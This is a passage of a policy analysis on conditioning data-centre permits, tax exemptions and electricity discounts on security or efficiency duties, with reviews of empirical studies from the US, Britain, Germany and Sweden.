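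The argument is that a company that puts a lot of money and engineers into security falls behind competitors that put them into better models. The public bears much of the harm if a foreign government steals a powerful model, so companies invest less in protection than the public would want. If good security were the only way to get a benefit that every leading company needs, they could all raise their standards together. IFP adds that most companies lack the expertise to stop the best attackers and would need help from the intelligence services, which a zone could also provide.

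This works only if all the leading companies need the zones. IFP notes that operators increasingly build their own power supply to avoid waiting for the grid. A company that can do so on private land gets the speed without the security obligations, which is the situation the proposal is meant to remove. Companies could also avoid the zones by building in the Gulf states, which offer cheap energy and large amounts of capital. IFP responds partly that companies building abroad are exposed to American export controls, but the exemption of November 2026 reduces that exposure for American companies in five countries.

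IFP also warns against asking for too much at once. A Biden executive order of January 2025 offered federal land to data centres on condition that they used clean power, and IFP objected that companies would need gas turbines in the near term because cleaner sources take longer. But IFP itself reports that the largest turbine maker had sold out beyond 2030, and in the model by Newkirk and colleagues, solar panels with batteries are ready well before a gas plant. Where there is enough land, a clean-power condition might therefore not delay a site at all. Advanced geothermal plants and small reactors, which IFP hopes to see in the zones, would take longer, and a rule that allowed only those would remove most of the benefit of advance approval.

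### Priority in Pennsylvania, duties in Australia, ratings in the EU

Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, announced the GRID Standards in his budget address of February 2026. Developers are to get faster permits and access to state tax credits if they bring or pay for their own power supply, deal openly with local communities, hire local workers and protect water supplies. They can also ignore the standards and apply for permits in the ordinary way. The conditions are unusually broad and concern the people who live near a data centre more than what happens inside it.

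At the start of 2026, Australia's federal government took a similar approach, publishing expectations for data centres and offering priority to projects that met them. By July it had moved to a legal requirement that data centres underwrite new supply and pay for connections.

Such a change may be partly because priority benefits only an operator that would otherwise wait behind someone else. If three of the ten projects in a queue meet the expectations, those three gain a lot, but if all ten meet them, nobody gains anything. An operator in no hurry can also decline to take part, leaving other customers to cover its unpaid costs. A government that wants every large data centre to cover its own costs therefore has reason to make payment compulsory and keep priority for things that only some sites can offer. The Australian Energy Market Commission's proposed reward for sites with storage or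 flexible demand fits this division.

Under a 2024 European Union regulation, operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment report each year to a European database. The figures yield four indicators: PUE, WUE, the share of renewable energy and the share of waste heat put to use. The regulation made reporting the first stage of a common rating scheme and left the rating for later. The figures come from sites that are already running, and reporting them earns the operator no permit or discount, so this is not pre-certification. Member states could still use the figures for that purpose. A government that wants to give a discount to sites with a PUE below 1.3 needs a source for that figure, and a common method of calculation makes it harder for operators to choose a method that gives a flattering result.

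### What an outsider can check

| Fact about the site | How an outsider can check it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the building | Visit, land records, satellite images | Very little |
| Electricity use | The grid company's meter | Generators on site need meters of their own |
| Physical security | Inspection, alarm records, test intrusions | Standards slip between visits |
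| Origin and number of chips | Purchase records, counting serial numbers | The operator moves chips after the count |
| Customers | Contracts, payments, ownership records | A shell company hides the real customer |
| What the chips are computing | Mostly the operator's own records | The records are false, or the operator doesn't know |

Chips can be moved after a facility is approved, so BIS wanted evidence that they were still there. BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* suggested that National VEU applicants use ping times, the time a machine takes to answer a signal from a secure server nearby. Given the speed of light in optical fibre, a reply that arrives within 2 milliseconds must come from a machine at most 200 km away. An operator can delay a reply to make a machine seem farther away, but it cannot make the signal travel faster than light. However, it could ship the chips elsewhere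 and leave a small machine behind to answer for them. To rule this out, the reply has to contain something that only the chip could produce, such as a signature made with a secret key inside it.

Electricity use gives an upper limit on the amount of computing. The 131 MW site that Newkirk and colleagues modelled has 100,000 H100 chips, so a site with a tenth of that supply cannot be running anything like as many. But the meter reading is nearly the same whatever the chips are doing, and small amounts of forbidden work disappear in the total. The November 2026 rule applies once a data centre provides restricted customers with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800:

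12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 chips  
760 chips × 1.31 kW = about 1 MW

That is less than 1% of the site's power, so an inspector would never detect such a customer from electricity meter readings and would have to look in the contracts.

The same rule makes an exception based on what the chips are computing. Restricted companies may still use foreign data centres for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a shopping site or social network shows its users. Training a recommender involves much the same arithmetic, on the same chips, as training a language model. An operator can ask its customer which it is training, and may be able to infer something from the pattern of traffic between chips. But a customer with a reason to lie can also disguise the traffic, and many customers insist that the operator not look at their data. Compliance with this part of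 the rule therefore depends largely on the customer's honesty and the operator's fear of penalties.

No scheme anywhere seems to give a data centre cheaper electricity in return for an AI safety certificate. IFP's zones are the closest proposal, and their conditions concern security against theft. Inspectors can check a data centre's locks, access records and staff vetting. They can learn little from the building about a company's conduct, such as whether it is training a dangerous model there or testing it properly before release, especially when the operator rents its chips to somebody else.

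### Conduct after approval

Critics of any such scheme can object that a certificate issued before a site opens is weak evidence of how the operator will behave afterwards. This hardly matters for some conditions, because a signed contract for new generation commits the operator before construction, and a server hall built without windows will remain windowless. The objection is much stronger for PUE, customers and the use of chips, none of which exist at approval.

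The Data Center VEU programme had the best defences, at least on paper. It combined regular reports with site inspections, and an operator had to tell BIS promptly about any important change. But a customer who arrived on 1 January would not appear in a regular report until 15 July, and many training runs can be completed in six and a half months. The operator would have to report the customer sooner only if the arrival counted as an important change. The 2025 version added a yearly outside audit, but the auditor confirmed compliance with a security standard and did not examine what customers were running.

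BIS could also threaten to revoke an operator's approval. A data centre needs new chips every few years, and often every few months while it is growing, so an operator that lost its approval would suffer quickly. But its existing chips would stay in place and could keep working for whoever controlled the building. Revocation therefore strongly deters operators that plan to expand but does little to deter those that already have all the chips they want. The host government's assurances matter most with the latter, because only that government can send in the police.

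The objection largely doesn't apply to the EU's method, because operators report how their sites performed over the past year. But the method offers no benefit that could be withdrawn for poor performance. A bad rating can embarrass an operator or lose it some customers, but it carries no direct penalty unless it is tied to a discount or a permit.

Schemes that reward developers with permits or priority are the most exposed to broken commitments, because the developer receives the benefit only once, as with a grid connection. In Pennsylvania, the promise to hire local workers falls due after the developer has received that benefit. Tax credits would give the state leverage for longer if it paid them annually. Australia's requirement to underwrite new electricity supply mostly avoids the problem if the contracts must be in place before the site connects.

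Approving Special Compute Zones in advance would be difficult because their security has to remain good for as long as there is a model worth stealing. But a 5 GW cluster is built in phases over several years, so the government could approve each phase, and release the finance for it, only after its own experts had tried to break into the previous one.

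## Statistical studies of energy prices, subsidies and location

According to the cost models, the largest British discount is worth only about 3% of an AI data centre's yearly costs, which suggests it would change few decisions. But companies don't always choose the site that a cost model would pick. Statistical studies examine where companies invested after prices or taxes changed. No published study seems to have isolated the effect of a conditional electricity discount on data centres. The closest evidence is on how energy prices affect manufacturers and how tax exemptions affect data centres.

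### Energy prices and acquisitions abroad

In *The impact of energy prices on industrial investment location*, Saussay and Sato (2024) found that, across 41 countries, cross-border acquisitions by manufacturers rise by 3.2% when the gap in energy prices between two countries widens by 10%. The extra deals go to the country with cheaper energy. According to an earlier manuscript (Saussay and Sato, 2023), the data cover 69,979 deals between 1995 and 2014, of which 22,241 crossed a border. The energy price for an industry in a given country combines the prices of oil, gas, coal and electricity, weighted by how much of each the industry uses there.

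The method is a gravity model, which economists borrowed from physics. The pull between two bodies grows with their mass and weakens with distance. In the same way, two countries do more business with each other if they are large and close together. Saussay and Sato add the ratio of energy prices. In simplified form:

Number of deals is proportional to: size of buyer's industry × size of target's industry × (energy price in target's country ÷ energy price in buyer's country)^−0.3

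The full model also divides by the appeal of all the other companies the buyer could have bought. The exponent of −0.3 is the study's estimate. If energy in the target's country becomes 10% cheaper, the last term rises to 0.9^−0.3, or 1.032, which is the 3.2% increase.

A country with cheap energy may also have low wages or a booming stock market. The model therefore includes a constant for each pair of countries, which absorbs distance, shared language and similar laws, and one for each country in each year, which absorbs anything that affects all its industries at once. That leaves differences between industries in the same country. Shale gas, for example, lowered energy prices much more for American chemical plants, which burn a lot of gas, than for industries that use little of it. This approach suits data-centre discounts fairly well, because they also lower prices for one industry but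 not others.

The average hides large differences between kinds of deal:

| Kind of deal | Rise in deals when the energy-price gap widens by 10% |
|---|---|
| All deals | 3.2% |
| Cross-border purchases of plants, divisions or other assets | 3.6% |
| Buyer in a rich country, target in a developing one | About 5% |
| Between rich countries, all industries | Small and not statistically significant |
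| Between rich countries, buyer in an energy-intensive industry | 3.2–3.5% |

Saussay and Sato call an industry energy-intensive if its energy costs exceed 4% of its value added. Data centres would probably qualify, since electricity is 5–10% of the cost of an AI data centre in the estimates given earlier, although that figure is a share of cost rather than of value added.

If data centres responded to electricity prices as strongly as these manufacturers, a country that would otherwise have 100 data centres would have 109 if it cut their electricity price by a quarter. All 109 would receive the discount, but only nine would have come because of it, a but-for share of 8%. Halving the price would attract 23 instead of nine and raise the share to 19%.

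But an acquisition is an imperfect stand-in for a new building. It changes who owns a factory without adding capacity, and the buyer may want the target's patents, brand or customers more than its energy supply. The factory also already has a grid connection, whereas the wait for one can decide where a new data centre goes. Few companies publish what they paid, so Saussay and Sato counted deals, which gives the purchase of a small workshop the same weight as that of a steelworks. Purchases of single plants and divisions are the closest to a decision about where to produce. They respond slightly more strongly to energy prices, but the difference could be due to chance.

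Saussay and Sato used the estimates to simulate a carbon price of $50 a tonne imposed only by the European Union. In the simulation, acquisitions of EU companies fall by 4.8% on average, from 0.8% in Sweden to 16.1% in Bulgaria, where energy causes more emissions. Acquisitions elsewhere rise by 0.6%. A moderate surcharge on data centres might likewise drive away only a small part of the investment, unless neighbouring locations are much cheaper and just as convenient.

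### Where American data centres go

Dozens of American states exempt data centres from sales tax, and they introduced the exemptions in different years. *Supply, Demand or Policy Driven?* (Tian, Chellappa and Gomez Martinez, 2025) uses these differences in timing to study the entry of new data centres into US counties from 2000 to 2023. Its method, staggered difference-in-differences, compares the change in places that have adopted a policy with the change over the same years in places that have not.

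Suppose State A introduces an exemption in 2012 and State B does not. Between 2011 and 2014, yearly entries rise from two to five in State A and from two to four in State B. Without the exemption, entries in State A would presumably also have grown by two, so the estimated effect of the exemption is one extra data centre a year.

Tian and colleagues found that state tax incentives significantly increase entries, particularly of public cloud sites and large colocation buildings. Land prices, broadband, skilled workers and nearby industries that use a lot of computing also matter. Local customers have come to matter less as distance has become less of a constraint, while tax incentives have come to matter more. This shift fits the earlier point that much AI computing can move, and suggests older studies may understate the effect of an incentive today.

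Two problems could make the effect look larger than it is. The first is that states do not choose at random when to introduce incentives. In 2009 Apple was considering North Carolina for a data centre but then showed more interest in Virginia, so North Carolina's legislature quickly passed a tax break worth an estimated $300 million over three decades, and Apple built there. A statistical study would record an incentive followed by a data centre, although the prospect of the data centre had also caused the incentive.

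The other is that a company may move a project across a state line. If State A's exemption draws one data centre away from State B, entries go up by one in A and down by one in B, a difference of two, even though the national total has not changed.

*Where the Cloud Rests* (Pan Fang and Greenstein, 2025) takes a different approach, comparing where colocation companies and the big cloud providers had sites in 2018 and 2019, when demand was fairly stable geographically. It finds that colocation companies favoured cities, where their customers are, while cloud providers built in a small number of less densely populated places and showed little sign of spreading to many more. *What Really Drives Data Center Location Decisions in the U.S.?*, a summary of the research by Rice Business at Pan Fang's university, reports that every metropolitan area with more than 700,000 people had at least one colocation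 provider, while many mid-sized cities had none. It ranks reliable power, water and fast internet connections above tax incentives. But data from two years cannot show what happens when one state changes its taxes, and these two years came before the AI boom.

The finding about cloud sites seems to conflict with NYU Tandon's *Map Shows Built-Up Areas With Most Data Centers*, which reports that 97.5% of American data centres are in cities. This is probably partly because a count of buildings gives a small server hall in Chicago the same weight as an enormous campus at the edge of a town. New sites are also planned for less densely populated places. Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber (2026) compiled 5,105 existing and announced campuses in *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion*. The sites planned for 2026–2030 are in neighbourhoods about a fifth as densely populated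 as neighbourhoods without data centres.

Hernandez-Cortes and her colleagues also calculated how much of the growth in pollution between 2024 and 2030 comes from building more data centres and how much from building them in different places. The change in location accounts for only 3%. They conclude that steering data centres elsewhere would do little for the environment. The calculation does not fully support this, because it measures only the shifts that companies have already announced. A policy strong enough to send most new sites to the cleanest grids could have a much larger effect, although the industry's present plans do not suggest that such a shift will happen without one. Many of the announced sites will never open. If all of them did, American data centres would use 2,086 TWh in 2030, twice the IEA's forecast for the whole world.

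*Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Bahar and Wright, 2026) describes a selection process that helps explain why tax incentives have a strong effect in one study but rank low in another. Operators first rule out every place that fails a few essential tests, such as access to power and fibre. They compare costs and incentives, and negotiate with local governments, only for the places that remain. An incentive can therefore decide between two shortlisted counties but cannot help one that has already been ruled out. An average over all US counties also mixes a few hundred places where a discount might work with a few thousand where it could not.

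Evidence from other countries is thinner. Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026), in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, tracked data-centre openings by country and year to see whether stricter rules on sending personal data abroad lead companies to build at home. Their average estimate is positive but too imprecise to show whether they do. If the effect of legal limits on data transfers is this hard to detect in international data, the effect of a modest price discount would be even harder to detect.

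### Cheap power as a cause and data centres as a cause

The price of electricity is difficult to study because data centres change it. Yue and Zeng at Georgia Tech found that electricity prices rise by about 5% after a data centre enters an area, in the areas where they could measure the effect cleanly. In *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (2026), Alvarez, Argente and colleagues also found a rise, which comes some time after the data centres arrive.

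Suppose a county attracts data centres because its power costs 8 cents per kWh, and they then push the price up to 8.4 cents. A researcher who later compares prices with the number of data centres will find a weaker link between cheap power and data centres than existed when the operators chose the county. The published price may also differ from what data centres pay, since some large ones negotiate private rates with the utility.

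In *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States*, Ma (2026) studied whether new power plants follow data centres, with data on 3,005 counties from 2010 to 2024. Ma used double machine learning. An algorithm first predicted each county's data-centre floor area and new generating capacity from its income, output, population density and other characteristics. Ma then checked whether counties with more data-centre space than predicted also got more new capacity than predicted.

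Ma estimates that, on average, a county adds about 3 MW more generating capacity in a year when its data-centre floor area grows 2.7-fold (95% confidence interval 1.6–4.5 MW). Limiting the influence of extreme cases such as northern Virginia reduces the estimate to 2 MW. The effect is positive in the West, negative in the Northeast and unclear in the Midwest and South. Ma also followed counties year by year after their first data centre. The estimate jumped in the third year, which is about how long a power plant takes to build, but the confidence interval was wide and included zero.

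Three megawatts is very little compared with a new 100 MW data centre. One reason the figure is so small is that a data centre can draw power from plants in other counties. The results also don't rule out existing power supplies as the main reason for where data centres go. Ma argues that they do, because they hold when data-centre space is measured a year before the new capacity. But an operator can choose a county for its spare capacity, use it up and leave the utility to build more, and developers announce large sites long before they open. The study doesn't include electricity prices, so it cannot show whether a discount would attract data centres.

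### From 90% to 30% in Georgia

Since 2018 Georgia has exempted qualifying data centres from sales tax on computers, other equipment and some building materials. An official evaluation in 2022 assumed that 90% of data-centre construction in the state was due to the exemption. *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025), written for the state's auditors, put the share at 30%.

Only the later figure comes from an analysis of Georgia's own experience. In 2022 the tax department could not release data on the companies using the exemption because there were so few of them, so the evaluators took the 90% figure from *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives*, a 2019 study of Virginia's exemption by JLARC, the state legislature's research and audit commission. People in the industry, who had an interest in keeping Georgia's exemption, had told the evaluators much the same, saying that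 an incentive might not "seal the deal" but that the lack of one could "kill the deal".

By 2025 Justice and Shepherd had records of 34 data centres that were using the exemption or had applied for it, along with a commercial database of data centres in all 50 states. Their fixed-effects model compares each place with itself over time, which removes the effect of permanent features such as climate and distance from the coast. It also adjusts for electricity rates, wages and the supply of workers.

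The 30% figure is still uncertain. Justice and Shepherd measured data-centre activity by employment, which they had to estimate from each building's floor area. The model also cannot account for everything that changed around Atlanta while the exemption was in force, such as the growth of a workforce and suppliers with experience of building data centres. If the exemption helped to start that growth, it also contributed to later projects that no longer needed it.

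The share may also have really fallen, because an exemption gives a state less of an advantage over its neighbours now that at least 37 states offer some kind of incentive. Repeal could still be risky, because a state that adopts an exemption after its neighbours only catches up with them, while a state that abolishes one falls behind. It could therefore lose a larger share of projects than it once gained.

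Virginia's officials still treat their tax exemption as important. According to *Comprehensive JLARC study on data centers highlights positive impacts to Virginia economy*, from the Virginia Association of Counties (VACo), JLARC's 2024 report said legislators could extend the exemption to maintain growth, let it expire to reduce growth, or adjust it to balance growth against energy use. Cardinal News' *A state study found that data center tax break was Virginia's 2nd best incentive* (2026) puts the return at $6.1 of labour income for each dollar of tax given up. This return depends on the but-for share, the proportion of investment that would not have happened without the exemption. If the $6.1 figure assumes a share of 90%, using Georgia's 30% would cut it to about $2.

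Both states' figures are high compared with those for other industries. Bartik (2018), in *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, reviewed 34 estimates from 30 American studies and concluded that typical incentives probably change the decisions of 2–25% of the companies that receive them. Data centres could reasonably exceed this range because they need few local workers and many of their customers can be anywhere, so they have more choice of location than a factory that depends on skilled staff and nearby suppliers. Still, Bartik's range is a reason to doubt the 90% figure, which would mean that almost every data centre in the state was there for the tax break.

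### What each induced project costs

Georgia's figures show how much depends on the share. The state gave up an estimated $474 million of sales tax in 2025. Spread over the 34 data centres, that is $13.9 million each. To find the cost of each one that the exemption attracted, divide this by the but-for share:

| But-for share | Data centres attracted, out of 34 | Tax given up in 2025 for each one attracted |
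|---|---|---|
| 90% (assumed in 2022) | 31 | $15.5 million |
| 30% (estimated in 2025) | 10 | $46.5 million |
| 12% (near the middle of Bartik's range) | 4 | $116 million |

These amounts are for one year and exclude local sales tax. The exemption continues as operators replace their servers. Some of the 34 had only applied and may not have claimed anything yet, in which case the average for those already benefiting is higher.

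Data centres that come because of the exemption bring in other taxes, but far less than the exemption costs. Justice and Shepherd estimate that if 30% of data-centre activity were due to the exemption, this extra revenue would be about $42 million in 2025. At 90% it would be $125 million, and the state's budget would still lose almost $350 million.

The wider economy may still gain from the exemption. Justice and Shepherd estimate that, at a but-for share of 30%, each dollar of tax given up from 2018 to 2030 adds $2.86 to the state's output. Collecting that dollar and spending it on schools, health care and other services would add $1.32. The exemption's effect falls roughly in proportion to the but-for share, and based on the evaluation's yearly totals, the two options add the same amount at a share of about 15%. The exemption would therefore add more than collecting and spending the tax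 at Bartik's upper limit of 25%, but less at 12%.

### From sales tax to electricity prices

A sales-tax exemption and an electricity discount can be worth similar amounts to an operator. ChinaTalk's 400 MW site spends $5.6 billion on hardware and just under $600 million on electricity over three years. Georgia's 4% state sales tax on the hardware would be $224 million, so an exemption is worth as much as a 37% cut in the electricity bill. At 80% load, that comes to $27 per MWh, not far below the Scottish discount of £24 ($31). If such an exemption does account for 30% of Georgia's data centres, an electricity discount of that size could plausibly have an effect of the same order.

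Operators may not treat a sales-tax exemption and an electricity discount alike. A company receives the exemption when it buys its servers, before they have earned anything, while an electricity discount is spread over years and a later government could withdraw it. The two benefits can also go to different companies. In a colocation building, the customer often gets the sales-tax exemption, while the operator may keep an electricity discount.

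A sales-tax exemption rewards operators for replacing their servers more often, while a discount per MWh rewards them for using more electricity. If chip prices fall, the tax exemption is worth less, but the electricity discount keeps its value.

The tax studies also cannot show how operators respond to the price of power. Justice and Shepherd include electricity rates in their model only to stop them from distorting the estimate for the exemption. In their review of earlier research, they describe the "cost and availability of electricity" as by far the most important consideration in choosing a site, and say that companies usually turn to incentives last, once they have a shortlist. That ranking combines cost with availability, but a discount changes only the cost, so it will not bring back a company that rejected a county because the grid is full.

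Georgia's exemption provides evidence on whether eligibility conditions can steer data centres. To qualify in a county with more than 50,000 people, a data centre must invest at least $250 million and create 25 well-paid jobs. In a county with fewer than 30,000 people, $25 million and five jobs are enough. The apparent aim was to send data centres to rural areas, but most are still around Atlanta. This is not surprising, because the lower threshold helps only projects too small to meet the higher one. At ChinaTalk's construction cost, the building alone for a 100 MW site costs $1 billion, which meets the investment requirement in any county. To move a large data centre, the state would have to offer a bigger discount in the places it prefers, as Britain does in Scotland.

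A low but-for share is also less of a problem if the government's aim is compliance. Suppose 100 data centres receive a discount for meeting an efficiency standard, and 88 of them would have been built in the same place without it. The discount is largely wasted as a way of attracting investment, but if 60 of those 88 improved their cooling to qualify, it still increased compliance. Measuring that effect requires knowing how many sites would have met the standard without the discount, which none of these location studies measured.

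## Evaluations of industrial electricity discounts given in return for efficiency duties

Britain, Germany and Sweden have all given manufacturers cheaper electricity on the condition that they save energy or audit their use of it, and researchers have compared plants that took the offer with similar plants that did not. These comparisons come closest to testing whether a conditional discount changes how a site runs. Britain extended its scheme to data centres in 2014.

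### The levy, the target and the buy-out

Since April 2001 most British businesses have paid the Climate Change Levy, a tax on each unit of electricity, gas and coal they buy. Martin, de Preux and Wagner (2014), in *The impact of a carbon tax on manufacturing*, put the original rate for electricity at 0.43p per kWh, about a tenth of the price manufacturers then paid. The levy as a whole added 15% to a typical business's energy bill.

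A company in an energy-intensive industry can avoid most of the levy by signing a Climate Change Agreement. Its trade association negotiates an industry-wide target with the government, usually for energy use per unit of output, with a milestone every two years. The company then signs its own agreement, with a target for one site or a group of sites, and starts paying the reduced levy. The discount was 80% in the early years. In 2013–2016 it was 90% for electricity and 65% for gas, according to *Evaluation of second Climate Change Agreements scheme* (2020), written by University College London researchers for BEIS, then the business and energy department.

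At each milestone the company reports its energy use and keeps the discount if it has met the target. Since the second scheme began in 2013, a company that misses its target loses the discount unless it pays a buy-out, a fixed fee for each unit of emissions above the target. The first scheme was less strict. Companies could make up a shortfall with emission allowances, and a site that missed its own target still kept the discount if its industry as a whole had met its target. About 250 sites or groups of sites benefited from that rule in 2004.

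### Plants with and without the discount

Companies choose whether to join the agreements, so those that join may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their energy use. Martin and colleagues addressed this by using the eligibility rules. At first, a plant could join only if it emitted pollutants covered by an older environmental law. Companies had not chosen which pollutants to emit with the levy in mind, so any gap that opened between eligible and ineligible plants after 2001 probably came from the discount.

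Over the first three years, plants that paid the full levy cut their electricity use sharply compared with plants in agreements. Their energy use per unit of output also fell, most at large and energy-intensive plants. Martin and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on jobs, revenue or closures, though their method could have missed small losses. *The impacts of climate change levy on business*, an earlier version of the study, likewise reports that joining an agreement made a plant's electricity use grow faster.

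The duty to save energy therefore achieved less than the tax it replaced. The discount also cost the Treasury £366 million in 2003, equal to 44% of what the levy raised.

The targets were probably too easy. On average, they required energy efficiency to improve by 11% between 2000 and 2010. The government expected an improvement of 4.8% without any policy, but another forecast put this at 9.5%, and a third predicted 11.5% with the levy in place. Industries could also choose their baseline year, and more than two-thirds chose one before 2000, which let them count savings they had already made. In 2002 they reported savings of 4.5 million tonnes of carbon a year, against a target of 2.5 million for 2010. A steep fall in steel production explains much of this, but other industries also beat their targets comfortably.

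In contrast, BEIS's evaluation of the second scheme found that between 2013 and 2016, sites in agreements used less electricity than comparable sites paying the full levy. The difference was 4.1% in industries that qualified under the environmental rules and 11.4% in those that qualified because energy was a large part of their costs. Turnover was also 5.1–5.5% higher at the sites in agreements.

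Both studies could be right if the targets had become stricter by then. But the turnover result looks too large for the discount alone to explain. If energy costs a site 10% of its turnover and the discount takes 15% off the energy bill, the site saves 1.5% of turnover, which is unlikely to raise its sales by 5%. Some other difference between the groups, such as a recovery in particular industries, probably explains part of the gap, and it could have affected the electricity figures too. BEIS also had only two earlier years for comparison, 2011 and 2012, when the first scheme was still running. Martin and colleagues' result is more reliable because they could check that their two groups had followed similar trends before the levy existed.

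### The data-centre agreement

techUK, the trade body for Britain's technology industry, began negotiating an agreement for data centres in 2009, and it came into force in July 2014. Only colocation sites qualify. techUK's *Climate Change Agreement for Data Centres* (2014) explains that energy was not a large enough part of the costs of companies that run servers for their own use.

The target was a 15% cut in PUE by 2020, from a 2011 baseline. A flat 15% would have been hardest on the sites that were already efficient, so the negotiators worked from the energy that goes to cooling and other overheads. Each site had to cut this by 30% for the same amount of computing:

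Target PUE = 1 + 0.7 × (baseline PUE − 1)

| Baseline PUE | Target PUE | Reduction in PUE |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.35 | 10% |
| 2.0 | 1.70 | 15% |
| 3.0 | 2.40 | 20% |

The 15% comes from the industry's average PUE, which was about 2. A site that cut its PUE from 3.0 to 2.4 would keep its discount, while one that went from 1.5 to 1.4 would miss its target despite wasting much less energy. A single PUE limit for all sites would avoid this, but the worst sites would have no reason to improve if they could not reach it.

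A data centre can also meet a PUE target by taking on more customers. Suppose a half-empty site uses 10 GWh for computing and 10 GWh for overheads, a PUE of 2.0. New customers raise computing to 15 GWh, but overheads rise only to 10.5 GWh because the cooling was already running. The PUE falls to 1.7 and the site meets its 2020 target without new equipment, although its total consumption has risen by more than a quarter. techUK told operators of new sites that growing occupancy would help them in this way.

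In 2014 the discount on the levy was worth £4.87 per MWh. Participants could also avoid another carbon charge, worth £8.67 per MWh, which brought the total saving to about £13.50. This is close to the £14 per MWh that the government now offers in North East England. The first 98 sites used about 2 TWh a year, an average of about 20,000 MWh each.

How hard an operator tries to save energy depends on the buy-out fee as well as the target. For illustration, if the fee were £20 a tonne and each MWh caused 0.4 tonnes of emissions, a site using 20,000 MWh that should have saved 15% but saved nothing would be 3,000 MWh over its target and owe £24,000. The levy discount alone would be worth £97,000, so the operator would do better to pay the fee than to leave the scheme. The government has since revised the actual fee, according to the update log of the Environment Agency's *Climate change umbrella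 agreement for the data centre sector* (2014).

The discount also weakened one incentive to buy renewable electricity. In 2014 companies paid no levy on renewable electricity, so they had none to reclaim, and techUK expected some operators to switch back to ordinary grid power. It saw little harm in this because it believed that buying renewable electricity in this way did not cause anyone to build more renewable capacity.

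Provisional figures in techUK's *Data Centre CCA results* (2019) showed that the industry had reached its final target two years early, though results at individual sites were mixed. techUK did not compare these sites with similar ones outside the scheme. Better cooling pays for itself to some extent, and many halls were presumably filling up, so much of the improvement might have happened without the scheme.

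### Germany's surcharge exemptions

Germany paid for renewable energy through an electricity surcharge, and from 2003 it exempted energy-intensive manufacturers from most of it. *Energy Tax Exemptions and Industrial Production* (Gerster and Lamp, 2024) explains that from 2008 a plant seeking the exemption had to prove that accredited outside experts had assessed its energy use and potential savings. An ISO 50001 audit covers similar topics. The rule, as Gerster and Lamp describe it, did not set a savings target.

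Gerster and Lamp show that larger plants more often found the exemption worth the paperwork. About three-quarters of eligible plants claimed it between 2010 and 2012, but the share was only 35% among plants just above the minimum size, compared with nearly all of the largest. Gerster and Lamp estimate that compliance cost companies €290 million in 2012 and almost €340 million in 2013, roughly a tenth of what the exemptions were worth. They do not count the certificates that companies obtained because of the rule.

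Until the rules changed for 2013, a plant generally had to use at least 10 GWh a year to qualify for the surcharge exemption. At the 2010 surcharge of 2.05 cents per kWh, a plant using 9.9 GWh owed €203,000, while an exempted plant using 10 GWh owed €25,000. The extra 0.1 GWh cost about €12,000, so a company just below the threshold had a strong reason to waste electricity. It would receive the exemption two years later, because the government based eligibility on past consumption.

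Gerster and Lamp used this threshold to study the policy, comparing plants just above and just below 10 GWh in 2008 and 2009, when the financial crisis made it hard for companies to adjust their consumption to exceed it. Two years later, the exemption had raised electricity use at the plants that received it by about 3.1 GWh, nearly a third of their earlier consumption. The estimate is imprecise, and in a narrower sample of companies that were more likely to qualify, it falls to 1.9 GWh and is not statistically significant. Still, the duty to have an outside assessment does not seem to have stopped plants from using more electricity once it became cheaper.

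The government lowered the threshold to 1 GWh for 2013 and removed most of the sudden jump in the bill. Newly exempted plants then used about 3% more electricity than similar non-exempt plants, and the gap grew to 7.7% by 2017 as the surcharge rose. Neither version of the policy had a significant effect on jobs, sales or exports. Investment did rise between 2014 and 2016, so some benefits may have taken longer to appear.

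The 2013 exemption cut the price of an extra kilowatt-hour by 31%, and the resulting increase in electricity use implies that a 10% price cut raises use by 1–2%. Part of the increase probably came from plants replacing other fuels with electricity. Data centres use little other fuel, so they would probably respond less to a price cut.

### Sweden's energy-efficiency programme

Sweden defined companies' duties much more precisely. In 2004, Sweden began taxing industrial electricity at the EU minimum of €0.50 per MWh after the European Commission objected to its zero rate. From 2005, it waived the tax for energy-intensive companies that joined the PFE efficiency programme.

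Stenqvist and Nilsson (2012), in *Energy efficiency in energy-intensive industries*, report that the terms required a company to audit its energy use, obtain a certificate for an energy management system and list ways to save electricity in the first two years. It then had three years to carry out every listed measure that would pay for itself within three years. If it broke the rules, it might have to repay the tax for the whole period.

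About 100 companies joined the Swedish programme. They were less than a tenth of those eligible but used 85% of the eligible electricity. Only 3% of companies using under 100 GWh a year joined, because their tax relief of less than €50,000 often did not cover the cost of the certificate and the other duties. The programme's certificates followed a Swedish standard and then EN 16001, the European forerunner of ISO 50001, so these results are useful evidence on making ISO 50001 a condition for relief. A data centre that draws 11 MW on average uses about 100 GWh a year. At the Scottish rate of £24 per MWh, a data centre using about 2 GWh a year would receive as much as the Swedish companies did at 100 GWh, so the cost of a certificate should not deter a large site from claiming a discount like Britain's.

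The Swedish Energy Agency reported that the programme saved 1,450 GWh a year, about 5% of what the participants used. Companies had told the agency that they already knew of the measures behind 32% of their technical savings, that they had found those behind 43% in the audit, and that they had found the rest by other means. Stenqvist and Nilsson concluded that companies would have made 30–50% of the total savings anyway. After also allowing for overlaps, they put the programme's savings at 689–1,015 GWh a year.

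They judged this a success because they estimated that the tax would have saved less, 375 GWh. That estimate assumes that a 1% rise in price cuts consumption by 1%, which is a high response. If Swedish companies had responded only as much as the German plants did in 2013, the tax would have saved 34–75 GWh.

The Swedish National Audit Office's *Energy efficiency in industry* (2013) was much less favourable and doubted that the programme had improved efficiency significantly. The agency running the programme had relied on companies' own estimates and deducted little for savings they would have made anyway. Participants' energy use had fallen no more than that of energy-intensive industries outside the programme, and their electricity use per unit of production value had hardly changed since 2005.

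These comparisons make the full 1,450 GWh difficult to believe, but they do not rule out Stenqvist and Nilsson's range, which is only 2–3% of the participants' electricity use and would be hard to detect across a recession. The true figure is probably near the bottom of the range or below it, because the deduction depends on what companies said they already knew, and companies that wanted the exemption to continue had reason to credit the programme.

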